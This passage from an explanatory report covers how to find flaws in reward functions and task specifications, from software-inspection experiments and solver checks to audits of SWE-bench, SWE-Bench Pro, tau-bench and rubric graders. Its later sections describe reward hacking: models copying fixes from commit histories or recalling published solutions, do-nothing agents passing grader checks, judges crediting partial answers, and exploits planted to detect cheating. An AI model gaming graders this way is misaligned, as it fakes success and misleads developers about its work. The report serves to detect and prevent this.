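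Regnell's group tested whether the perspectives lead people to different defects. Thirty students at Lund University each read one of two documents, with 15 students per document and five of those per perspective. The researchers found no significant difference between the perspectives in how many defects readers found or which ones. Readers with different perspectives often found the same defects. A team whose members read from different viewpoints may therefore find fewer additional defects than its organisers expect.

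Later attempts to pool the evidence were somewhat more favorable to checklists. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, concluded that teams using perspective-based reading to review requirements documents do better than unaided teams but worse than teams with checklists. He also found strong signs of researcher bias in the experiments.

Dieste, Fernández and colleagues, in *Analysis of Inspection Technique Performance*, collected 48 experiments, only three of which involved professionals. They found no significant differences between unaided, checklist and perspective-based reading of requirements. Across six experiments, teams with checklists found 0.94 times as many defects as unaided teams, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.58 to 1.53. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a reduction of about two-fifths to an increase of about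 half. Dieste and colleagues could not pool the comparisons of checklists with Porter-style scenarios, because the reports omitted the averages that their method required.

One clear difference appeared in three experiments on design documents, where individual readers with checklists found about two-thirds as many defects as those who worked through examples of how people would use the system, starting with the most important (ratio 0.66, interval 0.52 to 0.85). A reward reviewer could do something similar by following the robot through a normal delivery, a collision and a jammed belt, and adding up the reward at each step. The experiments did not test reward functions, but the method suits them because the return depends on whole episodes.

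Experience is a poor guide to who will find the most defects. In the NASA study, more experienced reviewers did not have higher detection rates. In a replication with 69 professional developers at three companies in Turkey, people with degrees related to software engineering found fewer defects than people with other degrees (*Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections*). Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, reports signs that detailed instructions help inexperienced inspectors but reduce the number of defects that experienced ones find. The warehouse's designers may want to include a packer among the reviewers and give the packer more detailed steps than they give the engineers.

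The detection rates in these comparisons combine omissions with other faults. A reward designer would want a separate rate for omissions, because people may be worse at noticing what is missing. The textbook chapter *Testing Analysis and Design Models* asserts that standard reviews focus on what a model contains and give no systematic way to search for what it lacks. Psychologists have tested people for a closely related weakness.

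### Missing branches in a fault tree

In 1978, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran a fault-tree experiment in which they showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The complete diagram had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh called "all other problems". Some people saw a version with three of the six branches removed. Everyone estimated how many out of every 100 failures belonged under each branch.

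Failures from the missing branches should have gone under "all other problems", and the complete diagram shows how many there would be. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results for students and for professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Readers | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share due |
|---|---|---|---|
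| Students | None | 7.8% | – |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, the students should have raised "all other problems" by 39 percentage points but raised it by only about 6. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to omissions as other people. The difference seems larger from their figures, because the mechanics made about 41 per cent of the adjustment they should have and the students only 16 per cent. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that knowledgeable people are less biased but still fail to adjust fully.

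In a second study by Slovic's group, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A reviewer who sees a short list of possible flaws in a reward might similarly conclude that the reward is fairly safe.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and concluded that the main problem is availability, meaning that people underrate causes that don't come to mind easily. Ambiguity about which heading a cause belongs under made the problem worse.

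Like a shortened diagram, a completeness checklist can keep a reviewer from thinking beyond its headings if they look thorough. A final question such as "Is there anything else?" helps no more than the diagram's branch for all other problems. The warehouse's reviewers could instead write down everything they think might go wrong before they see the checklist or the reward formula. The experiments support this precaution only indirectly, because the participants were estimating proportions, and someone whose job is to find missing branches might notice more of them.

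### Whether finding defects early saves money

Software engineers often defend early reviews with a curve that Barry Boehm popularized in 1981. It shows that a defect costs far more to fix at each later stage of a project. In *Experience with Fagan's Inspection Method*, Doolan (1992) calculated that a software group at Shell saved 30 hours for every hour it spent inspecting requirements.

A figure like Doolan's depends on what the defects would have cost if found later. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, found universal agreement that inspections are effective but considered their economics uncertain. Tim Menzies and colleagues later studied 171 software projects and did not find that defects cost more the later they were found. Rising cost is therefore a weak argument for reviewing rewards, although their result does not rule out large savings on particular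 projects.

Reward designers don't need the curve, because they usually know roughly what a training run costs. Editing the formula takes the same few minutes before or after training, so the main extra cost of a late fix is repeating the run. If a review costs $1,000 in engineers' time and a training run costs $5,000, the review pays for itself when it prevents more than one repeated run in every five projects. If a run takes ten minutes on a spare computer, it is cheaper to train the agent and watch what it does. This calculation leaves out flaws that nobody notices until the robot is at work, which could cost much more than a training run.

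### What a review leaves behind

Suppose a reward function has ten flaws and each reviewer has a 45 per cent chance of finding any one of them. One reviewer leaves 5.5 flaws on average. If a second reviewer's findings are independent of the first's, the expected number that both miss is

10 × (1 − 0.45)² ≈ 3.0

The two reviewers have about a 3 per cent chance of finding all ten defects. The designers would need four independent reviewers to bring the expected number of missed defects below one.

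Reviewers' findings are not independent if some flaws are harder for everybody to find. Suppose a specification has ten flaws, and each reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of the five easy ones and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the five hard ones. Each reviewer finds 45 per cent of the flaws on average, but extra reviewers help much less than they would if every flaw had a 45 per cent chance of being found.

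| Number of reviewers | Flaws left if all are equally hard to find | Flaws left if five are easy and five hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.7 |

The Lund experiment shows how large this effect was among real readers. Its two documents contained 29 and 30 known defects, and the average student found about 24 per cent of them. If all the defects had been equally hard to find, 15 independent readers would together have missed about half a defect per document on average. But going by the counts Regnell and colleagues published, all 15 missed five defects in one document and six in the other.

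With only two reviewers, the overlap made little difference. From the same counts, a randomly chosen pair would have missed about 60 per cent of the defects in one document and 62 per cent in the other, against 58 and 59 per cent if every defect had been equally hard to find. A second reviewer is therefore nearly as useful as the simple formula suggests, while a tenth reviewer may add very little. The detection rate matters more here. Whole teams of students achieved 45 per cent with scenarios on the cruise control, so that rate is a high estimate for one person. At the Lund students' rate, two reviewers would miss about six of the ten flaws.

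Designers don't know how many flaws a reward has, but they can estimate the number from how much the reviewers' lists overlap. Regnell and colleagues describe this approach, called capture-recapture, which biologists also use to count animals. In its simplest form, if one reviewer finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂/m

If one reviewer finds five flaws and the other finds four, with two in common, the estimated total is 5 × 4/2 = 10. Their combined list has seven, so about three remain to be found.

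The estimate is too low when some flaws are hard for every reviewer to find. With five easy and five hard flaws, each reviewer finds 4.5 on average and 3.25 appear on both lists, so the estimated total is about 6.2. Together the reviewers have found 5.75, so the designers would conclude that less than one flaw remained when more than four did. The estimate is most reassuring when both reviewers find the easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

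## Automated completeness checks

A program can easily find some of the defects that human reviewers miss. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, describe a tool that checks requirements written as tables, and report that it can detect many of the faults that Porter and Votta's readers were looking for in requirements written the same way. The tool mainly tests that every case has a rule and that no case has two conflicting rules.

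### Testing a small table by hand

The tool needs rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", and a list of the values that each variable can take. To look for missing cases, it joins the conditions p₁, p₂, …, pₙ with "or" and tries to find values that make the result false. That means satisfying

¬p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬pₙ

The tool looks for gaps with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. The formula is true when no rule applies, so any values the solver finds describe a case the rules miss. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the rules cover every case. To look for conflicts, the tool takes each pair of rules with different outcomes and runs the solver on pᵢ ∧ pⱼ, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the rules' conditions. Any solution is a case in which both rules apply.

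Suppose the warehouse designers have put a scale under the belt and want to pay the robot only when both sensors register a parcel. The light beam is either broken or clear. The scale reads heavy or light, or sends no data. The designers write three rules:

1. If the beam is broken and the scale reads heavy, pay 2.
2. If the beam is broken and the scale reads light, pay 0.
3. If the beam is clear, pay 0.

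All three conditions are false only when the beam is broken and the scale sends no data. If the beam is unbroken, rule 3 applies. If it is broken, rule 1 covers a heavy reading and rule 2 covers a light one.

The designers might add a fourth rule to discard the episode whenever the scale sends no data. That fills the gap but creates a conflict when the beam is clear and the scale sends no data, because rule 3 gives a reward of 0 and rule 4 discards the episode. Applying rule 4 only when the beam is broken removes the conflict.

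| Beam | Scale | Rules 1 to 3 | With rule 4 | With rule 4 limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Heavy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken | Light | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Broken | No data | None | 4 | 4 |
| Clear | Heavy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clear | Light | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clear | No data | 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 |

A person can check six combinations by eye, but twenty true-or-false sensors have more than a million, so the tool uses a solver instead of listing them all.

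As in control software, an "otherwise" rule would have hidden the gap. With "otherwise, the reward is 0", a robot with a broken scale would have received no reward for its deliveries. Reward code often contains such a default, so designers have to write out the cases before they can use the test.

### Missing cases in the A-7 requirements

Heitmeyer and colleagues ran their tool on a revised version of the flight software requirements for the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft. A team of computer scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory, including one of the tool's developers, had already reviewed the document, and so had a team of the engineers who maintained the software.

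The researchers first used the tool to check 36 tables, with 98 rows in total, that give the value of a variable under different conditions. The tool reported 19 errors, of which 17 were real. The two false alarms involved values that describe combined settings of two input devices. The tool lacked the information about the devices needed to verify these rows, so the researchers confirmed by hand that they were correct.

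All 17 real errors were missing cases. Nine arose because the tables gave no behaviour for the third value of one variable. Three more arose because a revision of the document increased the number of steering phases from three to four, and nobody updated some of the tables. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that reviewers are more likely to notice conflicts than gaps because two conflicting entries are both visible in the table, while finding a missing entry requires knowing every value the variable can take. The A-7 document gave some of those values on other pages and omitted others. Its reviewers were in much the same position as the people who saw a fault tree with missing branches.

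The researchers also checked three tables that control changes between the software's operating modes. In 700 rows, the tool found 57 conflicts, 54 of them in the table for weapons. Many are certainly errors, but the researchers think a few involve events that can't happen. In one conflict, a single event could switch the navigation system from its current mode to either of two others. Analyzing all the tables took about four minutes on a 1990s workstation.

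The tool did not check the mode tables for missing cases. In this notation, an event omitted from the table leaves the mode unchanged, so every event has a defined result and the check would always pass. The table looks the same whether an engineer forgot an event or meant it to have no effect, just as a reward formula looks the same whether an outcome was forgotten or deliberately given zero reward.

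Automation also saves reviewers' time. *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) reports that manually inspecting the tables for the shutdown system of Canada's Darlington nuclear plant cost millions of dollars. David Parnas, who observed the inspection, thought the reviewers spent too much effort on simple checks and too little on harder safety questions.

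### False alarms in the TCAS II analysis

Mats Heimdahl and Leveson built a similar tool and applied it to large parts of the requirements for TCAS II, a system that helps commercial aircraft avoid collisions. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that it found errors that an extensive manual review had missed. But it also produced many false alarms, which *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements* attributes to the way the tool's first version simplified formulas. That version gave each comparison its own true-or-false variable and ignored its meaning. A solver that works this way can treat "x − y > 1200" and "x ≤ 1200 + y" as both true, although no numbers satisfy both.

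In *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements*, Czerny and Heimdahl tested some of the most complex conditions in the specification, which is a little over 400 pages long. They compared the conditions for downgrading a nearby aircraft to ordinary traffic with the conditions for declaring it a threat. The tool reported more than four million ways in which both sets of conditions might hold at once.

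The researchers suspected that their model lacked some information, and they found a missing fact. Whenever a certain input about another aircraft's altitude reporting was true, a related part of the state machine had to be in the state "Yes". They added this fact, turned on routines for simple reasoning about comparisons, and reran the analysis, which found no conflicts. A theorem prover, which reasons about formulas more thoroughly but more slowly, had run on the original conditions for over a day before the researchers stopped it. With the added fact, it finished in 45 seconds.

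Czerny and Heimdahl also checked 14 other pairs of conditions. They found straight away that five had no conflicts. The other nine produced between four and 403 conflict reports each, which the theorem prover reduced to between one and 46. The remaining reports looked genuine, so the researchers sent them to the specification's maintainers. The maintainers replied that they read the notation as giving a transition out of a higher-level state precedence over one out of a lower-level state, which meant that none of the nine pairs conflicted.

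The researchers chose difficult conditions, so these figures do not give a false-alarm rate for the whole specification. The A-7 tables were also easier to analyse because they divided the requirements into small pieces by operating mode. Newer solvers can handle arithmetic directly, and *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* uses one to check the kind of requirements tables that engineers write in Simulink, a widely used design tool. But a better solver would still lack the information that the maintainers gave priority to higher-level states.

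Adding facts to remove false alarms can also hide real problems. If the warehouse designers specified in a tool that an empty-handed robot can't put a parcel on the belt, the tool would drop every report about that case, including the one that could have led them to the gripper in the light beam. Each added fact is an environment assumption and needs the same review as the other assumptions.

### Requirements that no program can meet

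A specification can have exactly one rule for every case and still be impossible to satisfy in some sequences of events. Suppose the robot must deliver each parcel within 45 seconds of a request, must stand still while a packer is within 2 metres, and needs 30 seconds for a trip. The two requirements do not contradict each other, because the robot can meet both when no packer comes near. But if a packer stands beside it for 20 seconds during a delivery, the delivery takes at least 50 seconds unless the robot moves while the packer is there, so it has to break one of the requirements.

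A specification is realizable if some program meets it whatever the environment does, within the stated assumptions. The difference from ordinary consistency lies in the order of the quantifiers. If φ(x, y) means that the inputs x and outputs y satisfy the requirements, then

consistent: ∃x ∃y φ(x, y)

realizable: ∃f ∀x φ(x, f(x))

where f is a program that chooses each output from the inputs it has received so far. Consistency needs only one run that works, while realizability needs a program that works in every run. A tool can test this by treating the problem as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation. If the environment can win, its winning moves show the designers what went wrong, which here would be a packer who stays put. FRET, an open-source tool from NASA, offers the check for requirements written in a restricted form of English.

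The check takes much more computation than a search for missing table entries. For requirements in full linear temporal logic, a standard notation for behaviour over time, the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Many tools therefore accept only a simpler language, as GR(1) synthesis does.

The designers could repair the example by assuming that packers block the robot for at most 15 seconds per request. The robot then has just enough time, and the specification becomes realizable. But the robot could break the assumption by parking beside a packer, so the designers would need to check well-separation too. Even then, the program may do something useless. For example, Conner and colleagues found robot strategies that circled without ever reaching their goal.

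A reward function cannot fail a realizability check in the same way, because some policy always achieves the best possible score, or comes close, even when the requirements behind the reward conflict. The weights determine which requirement the robot breaks. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for a late parcel and 0.5 for moving near a packer. Whenever waiting would make a parcel late, it scores 0.5 higher by driving past the packer. Designers can settle such conflicts deliberately if they run the check on their list of requirements before choosing any weights.

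### A language model as critic

A language model can review a draft in plain English or code, without the formal rules that solvers need. Creus Castanver and colleagues used one to criticise draft reward machines, giving it instructions much like a completeness checklist. The model must confirm that the machine handles every possible change in the important conditions, identify missing edge cases, suggest penalties for failures that the draft treats too lightly, and look for unreachable states and unintended loops. It then either approves the machine or lists changes. A separate critic reviews the code that detects events.

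The first of these checks is weaker than it looks, because the required format includes an "else" transition that covers any forgotten event. The critic therefore has to understand the task to notice omissions.

People stepped in on three of the seven groups of tasks:

- In a puzzle with a key and a locked door, the first draft did not cover an agent that drops the key after picking it up. A person asked for a transition that reflects the lost progress.
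- In a larger puzzle with several rooms, the rewards were too rare for the agent to learn from, so a person suggested rewarding it for entering new rooms.
- In a set of robot-arm tasks called Meta-World, the rewards led the robot to grasp an object without moving it to its destination. A person changed the sizes of the rewards.

These cases do not give a detection rate for the critic. A person could take the critic's place in any round, so it may not have had a chance to find every problem. Creus Castanver and colleagues also do not compare machines written with and without the critic. For another 1,000 tasks, they used a language model to judge whether the machines were correct, so any omission the judge missed would have counted as a success.

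Two of the published machines contain errors that a simple program could find. One of them, which needed no human correction, is for Craftium, a game like Minecraft in which the agent has to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. As printed, the machine declares four states but has a transition to a fifth. It also lists the rewards for stone, iron and diamond under the starting state, which has no transitions for those events. An agent that followed the printed machine would be rewarded only for collecting wood. The agent in the experiment learned the whole sequence, so the code probably differed from the printed version. A type check, like the one the A-7 tool ran before looking for gaps, would catch the undeclared state.

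The other error is in the Meta-World machine. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that their machines preserve the best policy for the original task, partly because no cycle has a positive total reward. The printed Meta-World machine has one:

| Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper comes near the object | Near | +0.2 |
| Gripper grasps the object | Holding | +0.4 |
| Gripper lets go | Start | −0.4 |

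Each round earns 0.2, because letting go returns the machine to the start but cancels only the reward for grasping. The gripper can repeat the cycle by staying beside the object for a moment before grasping it again. Completing the task earns 2.9 in total, so 15 rounds would earn more without discounting. The robots may not have learned this loop in training, and in most of the tasks they succeeded more often than robots rewarded only for success. Still, a standard shortest-path algorithm can detect every such cycle when run on the rewards with their signs reversed, which takes a fraction of a second for only five states.

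One could test a critic directly by deleting transitions from a machine that people have already checked. For example, one published machine, for a puzzle with two locked doors, has eight transitions besides the "else" ones. Deleting each in turn gives eight drafts, each with one known omission, and the critic's detection rate is the share of these omissions it detects. Any problems it reports in sound, unaltered machines would count as false alarms. This test would probably overestimate the critic's ability, because keys and doors are familiar from many games, while the omissions that matter most may be ones that nobody has written about.

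### Testing what a specification rules out

AutoSpec, the program that removed a trap from a task with nine rooms, changes a specification only if a trained agent falls short of the designer's required success rate. It can remove starting points, narrow the target or safe region, add a waypoint, or add another route. It tries these changes in a fixed order and keeps the first that raises the success rate enough.

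Ambadkar and colleagues call a specification under-specified when it is too coarse for an agent to learn from. But a specification can be easy to learn from and still be incomplete in Leveson's sense. If the warehouse task were specified as interrupting the light beam, a robot that waved its gripper would succeed every time, and AutoSpec would not change the specification.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, measure how much unwanted behaviour a specification allows. They train language models to write specifications for existing programs. A verifier can prove that a program satisfies its specification, but this does not show that the specification is any good, because every program satisfies a condition that is always true. If ⟦P⟧ is the set of input-output pairs that the program can produce and ⟦S⟧ is the set that the specification allows, the verifier checks that

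⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧

Completeness is the reverse, ⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦P⟧, which means that the specification allows nothing the program cannot do.

To estimate completeness, SpecRL runs the program on inputs that a language model suggests, then has the model replace the correct outputs with wrong ones. The score is the share of these wrong input-output pairs that the specification rejects. In one example, the program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The weaker of two specifications requires only that the result for a non-empty list be at least as large as every number in it. The stronger one also requires the result to be in the list.

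| Input | Wrong output | Weaker specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | Allows it | Rejects it |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | Allows it | Rejects it |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Empty list | 99 | Allows it | Allows it |
| **Score** | | **0.25** | **0.75** |

Both specifications pass the verifier, but neither covers empty lists. A perfect score would not prove a specification complete, since the tests might have missed its weaknesses. Huang and colleagues therefore have a language model look for wrong outputs that could still pass, and add tests for them.

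The score serves as a reward in training. On problems unlike the training data, a model with 7 billion parameters trained this way had a verification success rate about 50 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained only on examples. Its completeness score was about 26 per cent higher.

Reward designers could adapt the method by starting from a good delivery and altering the outcome. The parcel might be broken, the parcel might be an old one that the robot has put back, the gripper might be empty, or the robot might hit a shelf on the way. The warehouse robot's original reward gives 2 in the first three cases and penalizes only the collision, so it would score 0.25. SpecRL can identify an altered output as wrong because its programs always give the same output for the same input. The warehouse has no such program, so a person would have to confirm that each altered outcome is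 bad. Huang and colleagues point out that their measure compares a specification with a program and does not infer the program's purpose, so a specification that perfectly described a faulty program would get the highest score.

### Variables the tool was not given

The corrected rules for the beam and scale have no gaps or conflicts, but they still reward the robot for putting a parcel it has already delivered back on the belt, because that parcel weighs as much as a new one. A solver cannot detect this because the rules have no variable for whether the robot has delivered the parcel before.

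The tool becomes useful again once the designers add that variable. If its values were "new", "old" and "barcode unreadable", and rule 1 applied only to new parcels, the tool would report the other two values as missing cases. The designers could easily have forgotten the unreadable barcode. Similarly, the A-7 tool found the missing steering phase because the revised document listed all four phases.

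A language model, unlike a solver, can suggest a new variable from its general knowledge, but the variable has to exist in the environment. Creus Castanver and colleagues instruct their model to detect events using only a short list of facts, such as the agent's position, what it is carrying and which objects are on the grid. If the warehouse had a similar list, a critic might well suggest a variable for broken parcels, but nobody could write the rule if the simulator did not record breakage.

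## Checks on tasks and graders for language models

A task that trains a language model to write code usually has three parts. The prompt describes the work, such as a bug to fix. The sandbox is an isolated computer that holds the project's files and lets the model run commands. The grader is a set of tests that runs when the model finishes, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Tests can't score an answer to a medical question, so for such tasks developers often write a list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, and have a second model judge which criteria the answer meets. The judging model can also give an overall score without a rubric.

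The criteria that exposed the warehouse robot's flaws lead to similar questions about these parts.

| Criteria | Part of the task | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cases | Tests or rubric | What score does an empty answer get? |
| Omitted outcomes | Rubric or judging model | How could an answer get worse without losing any reward? |
| Time limits and loops | Token limit | What score does an attempt get if it runs out of tokens? |
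| Environment assumptions | Sandbox | Can the model find the solution or change the tests? |

Several groups have asked similar questions when auditing the benchmarks that developers use to measure models. This section uses benchmarks as a proxy for training tasks because developers can build both from a project's past bugs and the tests that came with the fixes. A flaw that makes a benchmark score misleading also changes the model when it occurs in a training task.

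### Audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from resolved bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. After a correct fix, the tests that failed on the old code should pass, and those that already passed should still pass.

OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and on whether its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question or reported another major problem.

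One task shows both faults. The bug report described a function that ignored a setting called "copy", but the test passed only if the function warned that the setting was out of date, in the exact words that the project's maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

Developers reviewing SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI flagged 38.3 per cent of them for problems with their descriptions and 61.1 per cent for problems with their tests. OpenAI removed 68.3 per cent in all, which it thought was probably too many, and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on the new one. Average scores across several agent set-ups also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

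The screening still missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests enforced details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the description never gave, so many valid solutions failed at once.
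- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for work that the description did not request. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous problems.

At least 82 of the 500 tasks (16 per cent) were therefore flawed, although three people had approved each one. The 2024 screening removed about 1,160 tasks. Even if all of those were flawed, the screening caught at most about 93 per cent of the flawed tasks, because it missed these 82. The true rate must be lower, because some of the removed tasks were sound and nobody audited 362 of the 500 tasks in the same way.

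The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing which tasks a strong model kept failing. A team preparing new training tasks can get the same help by running an existing model on them first. But repeated failure mainly exposes tests that reject good work. Tests that accept bad work lead to reward hacking, and they are more likely to be found in tasks the model passes. The 2024 screening had no direct question about such tests either, although developers could use a free-text comment to mention tests that were easy to game.

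The benchmark also relied on the environment assumption that models had not seen the solutions. OpenAI tested this by having GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called "edit_only", which the tests used but the description did not clearly require. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had added this parameter. A model trained on such tasks could earn the reward only by remembering the published fix or guessing its details, and training would reinforce whichever worked.

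### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their prompts, tests and models' attempts. AI agents with access to each flagged task's code investigated it several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

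The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and can therefore pass an incomplete fix. Engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1 per cent. A developer who relied on the agents alone would have kept more of the tasks that a model could exploit in training.

In an independent audit, a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* checked the whole set and found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, because of ambiguities or tests that were too narrow. OpenAI's two reviews give similar figures, 23 and 25 per cent, if tasks with weak tests are left out.

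Models still pass many of the broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 27.4 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7 per cent of the benchmark. Weak tests account for only 4.1 points of that. To pass the rest, the model met requirements that the prompt omitted or misstated, or that a correct solution did not need. The engineers' figures lead to the same conclusion.

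A model might do this by inferring from nearby code what the maintainers wanted, or by looking up the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this kind of cheating solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information it would not have in the real setting the task imitates. NIST used an automated tool to search past evaluations for cheating and had people confirm each case the tool reported, but it warns that the tool may have missed others. Before training, a developer can check whether a task exposes its known solution by searching the sandbox for the solution's text.

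### What an agent earns for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build tests of AI agents. One benchmark Zhu's group examined, τ-bench, has agents handle customers' requests to an airline or a shop while following the company's rules. The grader compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one, and on some tasks also checks for certain text in the agent's replies.

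In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that never replies. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6.0 per cent of the shop tasks. Some other tasks require only trivial text, such as "4", which an agent can supply by answering at random or sending the customer all the data it has.

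Suppose a developer trained a model on the airline tasks, and it could at first complete 30 per cent of them by trying. Doing nothing would earn more on average, a reward of 0.38, so training could push the model towards doing nothing. It would then stop practising the tasks that need a change to the database, much as the warehouse robot stopped practising deliveries once it had learned to crash.

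When an agent cannot give a customer a refund, the grader should check that the agent told the customer why. Otherwise, an agent that returns nothing may pass. A developer can find such faults with a few lines of code and no trained model. They can write one agent that returns nothing, one that repeats the prompt and one that outputs everything it can find, then run all three on every task. Any task that one of these agents passes needs a closer look.

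These simple agents would not find an exploit that takes several deliberate steps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in an existing benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A program can detect when an agent has used a planted exploit, so people or judging models don't have to recognize the cheating. Efroni measures how often models cheat and whether warnings in the prompt prevent it, including warnings that don't anticipate the particular exploit. The same tasks could also measure how often reviewers find the exploits without knowing where they are, although planted flaws may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

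### How rubric graders fail

Graders that use a rubric can fail because the judging model applies a criterion wrongly or because the rubric has no criterion for something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of the criteria that the judging model accepted:

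R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judging model marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Some runs used a weak judging model, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies also checked the answers but had no effect on training.

Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as wrong when the judging model accepted a criterion and all three panel members rejected it. They collected 53,447 wrong credits, had a language model describe the reason for each, and then grouped the descriptions. The examples in this table are invented.

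| Failure | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | States the dose and the daily maximum | States only the dose |
| Incomplete enumeration | 3.1% | Lists four warning signs | Lists three |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | Tells the patient to see a doctor | Calls the symptoms serious and gives no advice |
| Missing supporting element | 16.6% | Advises against aspirin because of the bleeding risk | Advises against aspirin |
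| Concept substitution | 8.3% | Recommends a blood test for iron | Recommends a blood test for sugar |
| Topical alignment | 21.1% | States that the fever usually lasts three days | Discusses fever |

The most common failure was that the judging model accepted criteria that answers only partly met, even though its instructions told it to reject a criterion if the answer missed any part of it. A reviewer who read those instructions would have had no reason to object. A better precaution is to split compound criteria before training. If "states the dose and the daily maximum" becomes two criteria, an answer with only the dose gets only part of the credit. Splitting would help less with topical alignment, where the judging model accepts an answer because it is about the right subject.

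The weak judging model gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of wrong credits was nearly the same. Its errors also became more important during training. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judging model had begun to accept since the previous checkpoint and measured the weighted share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judging model, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With the strong one, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise.

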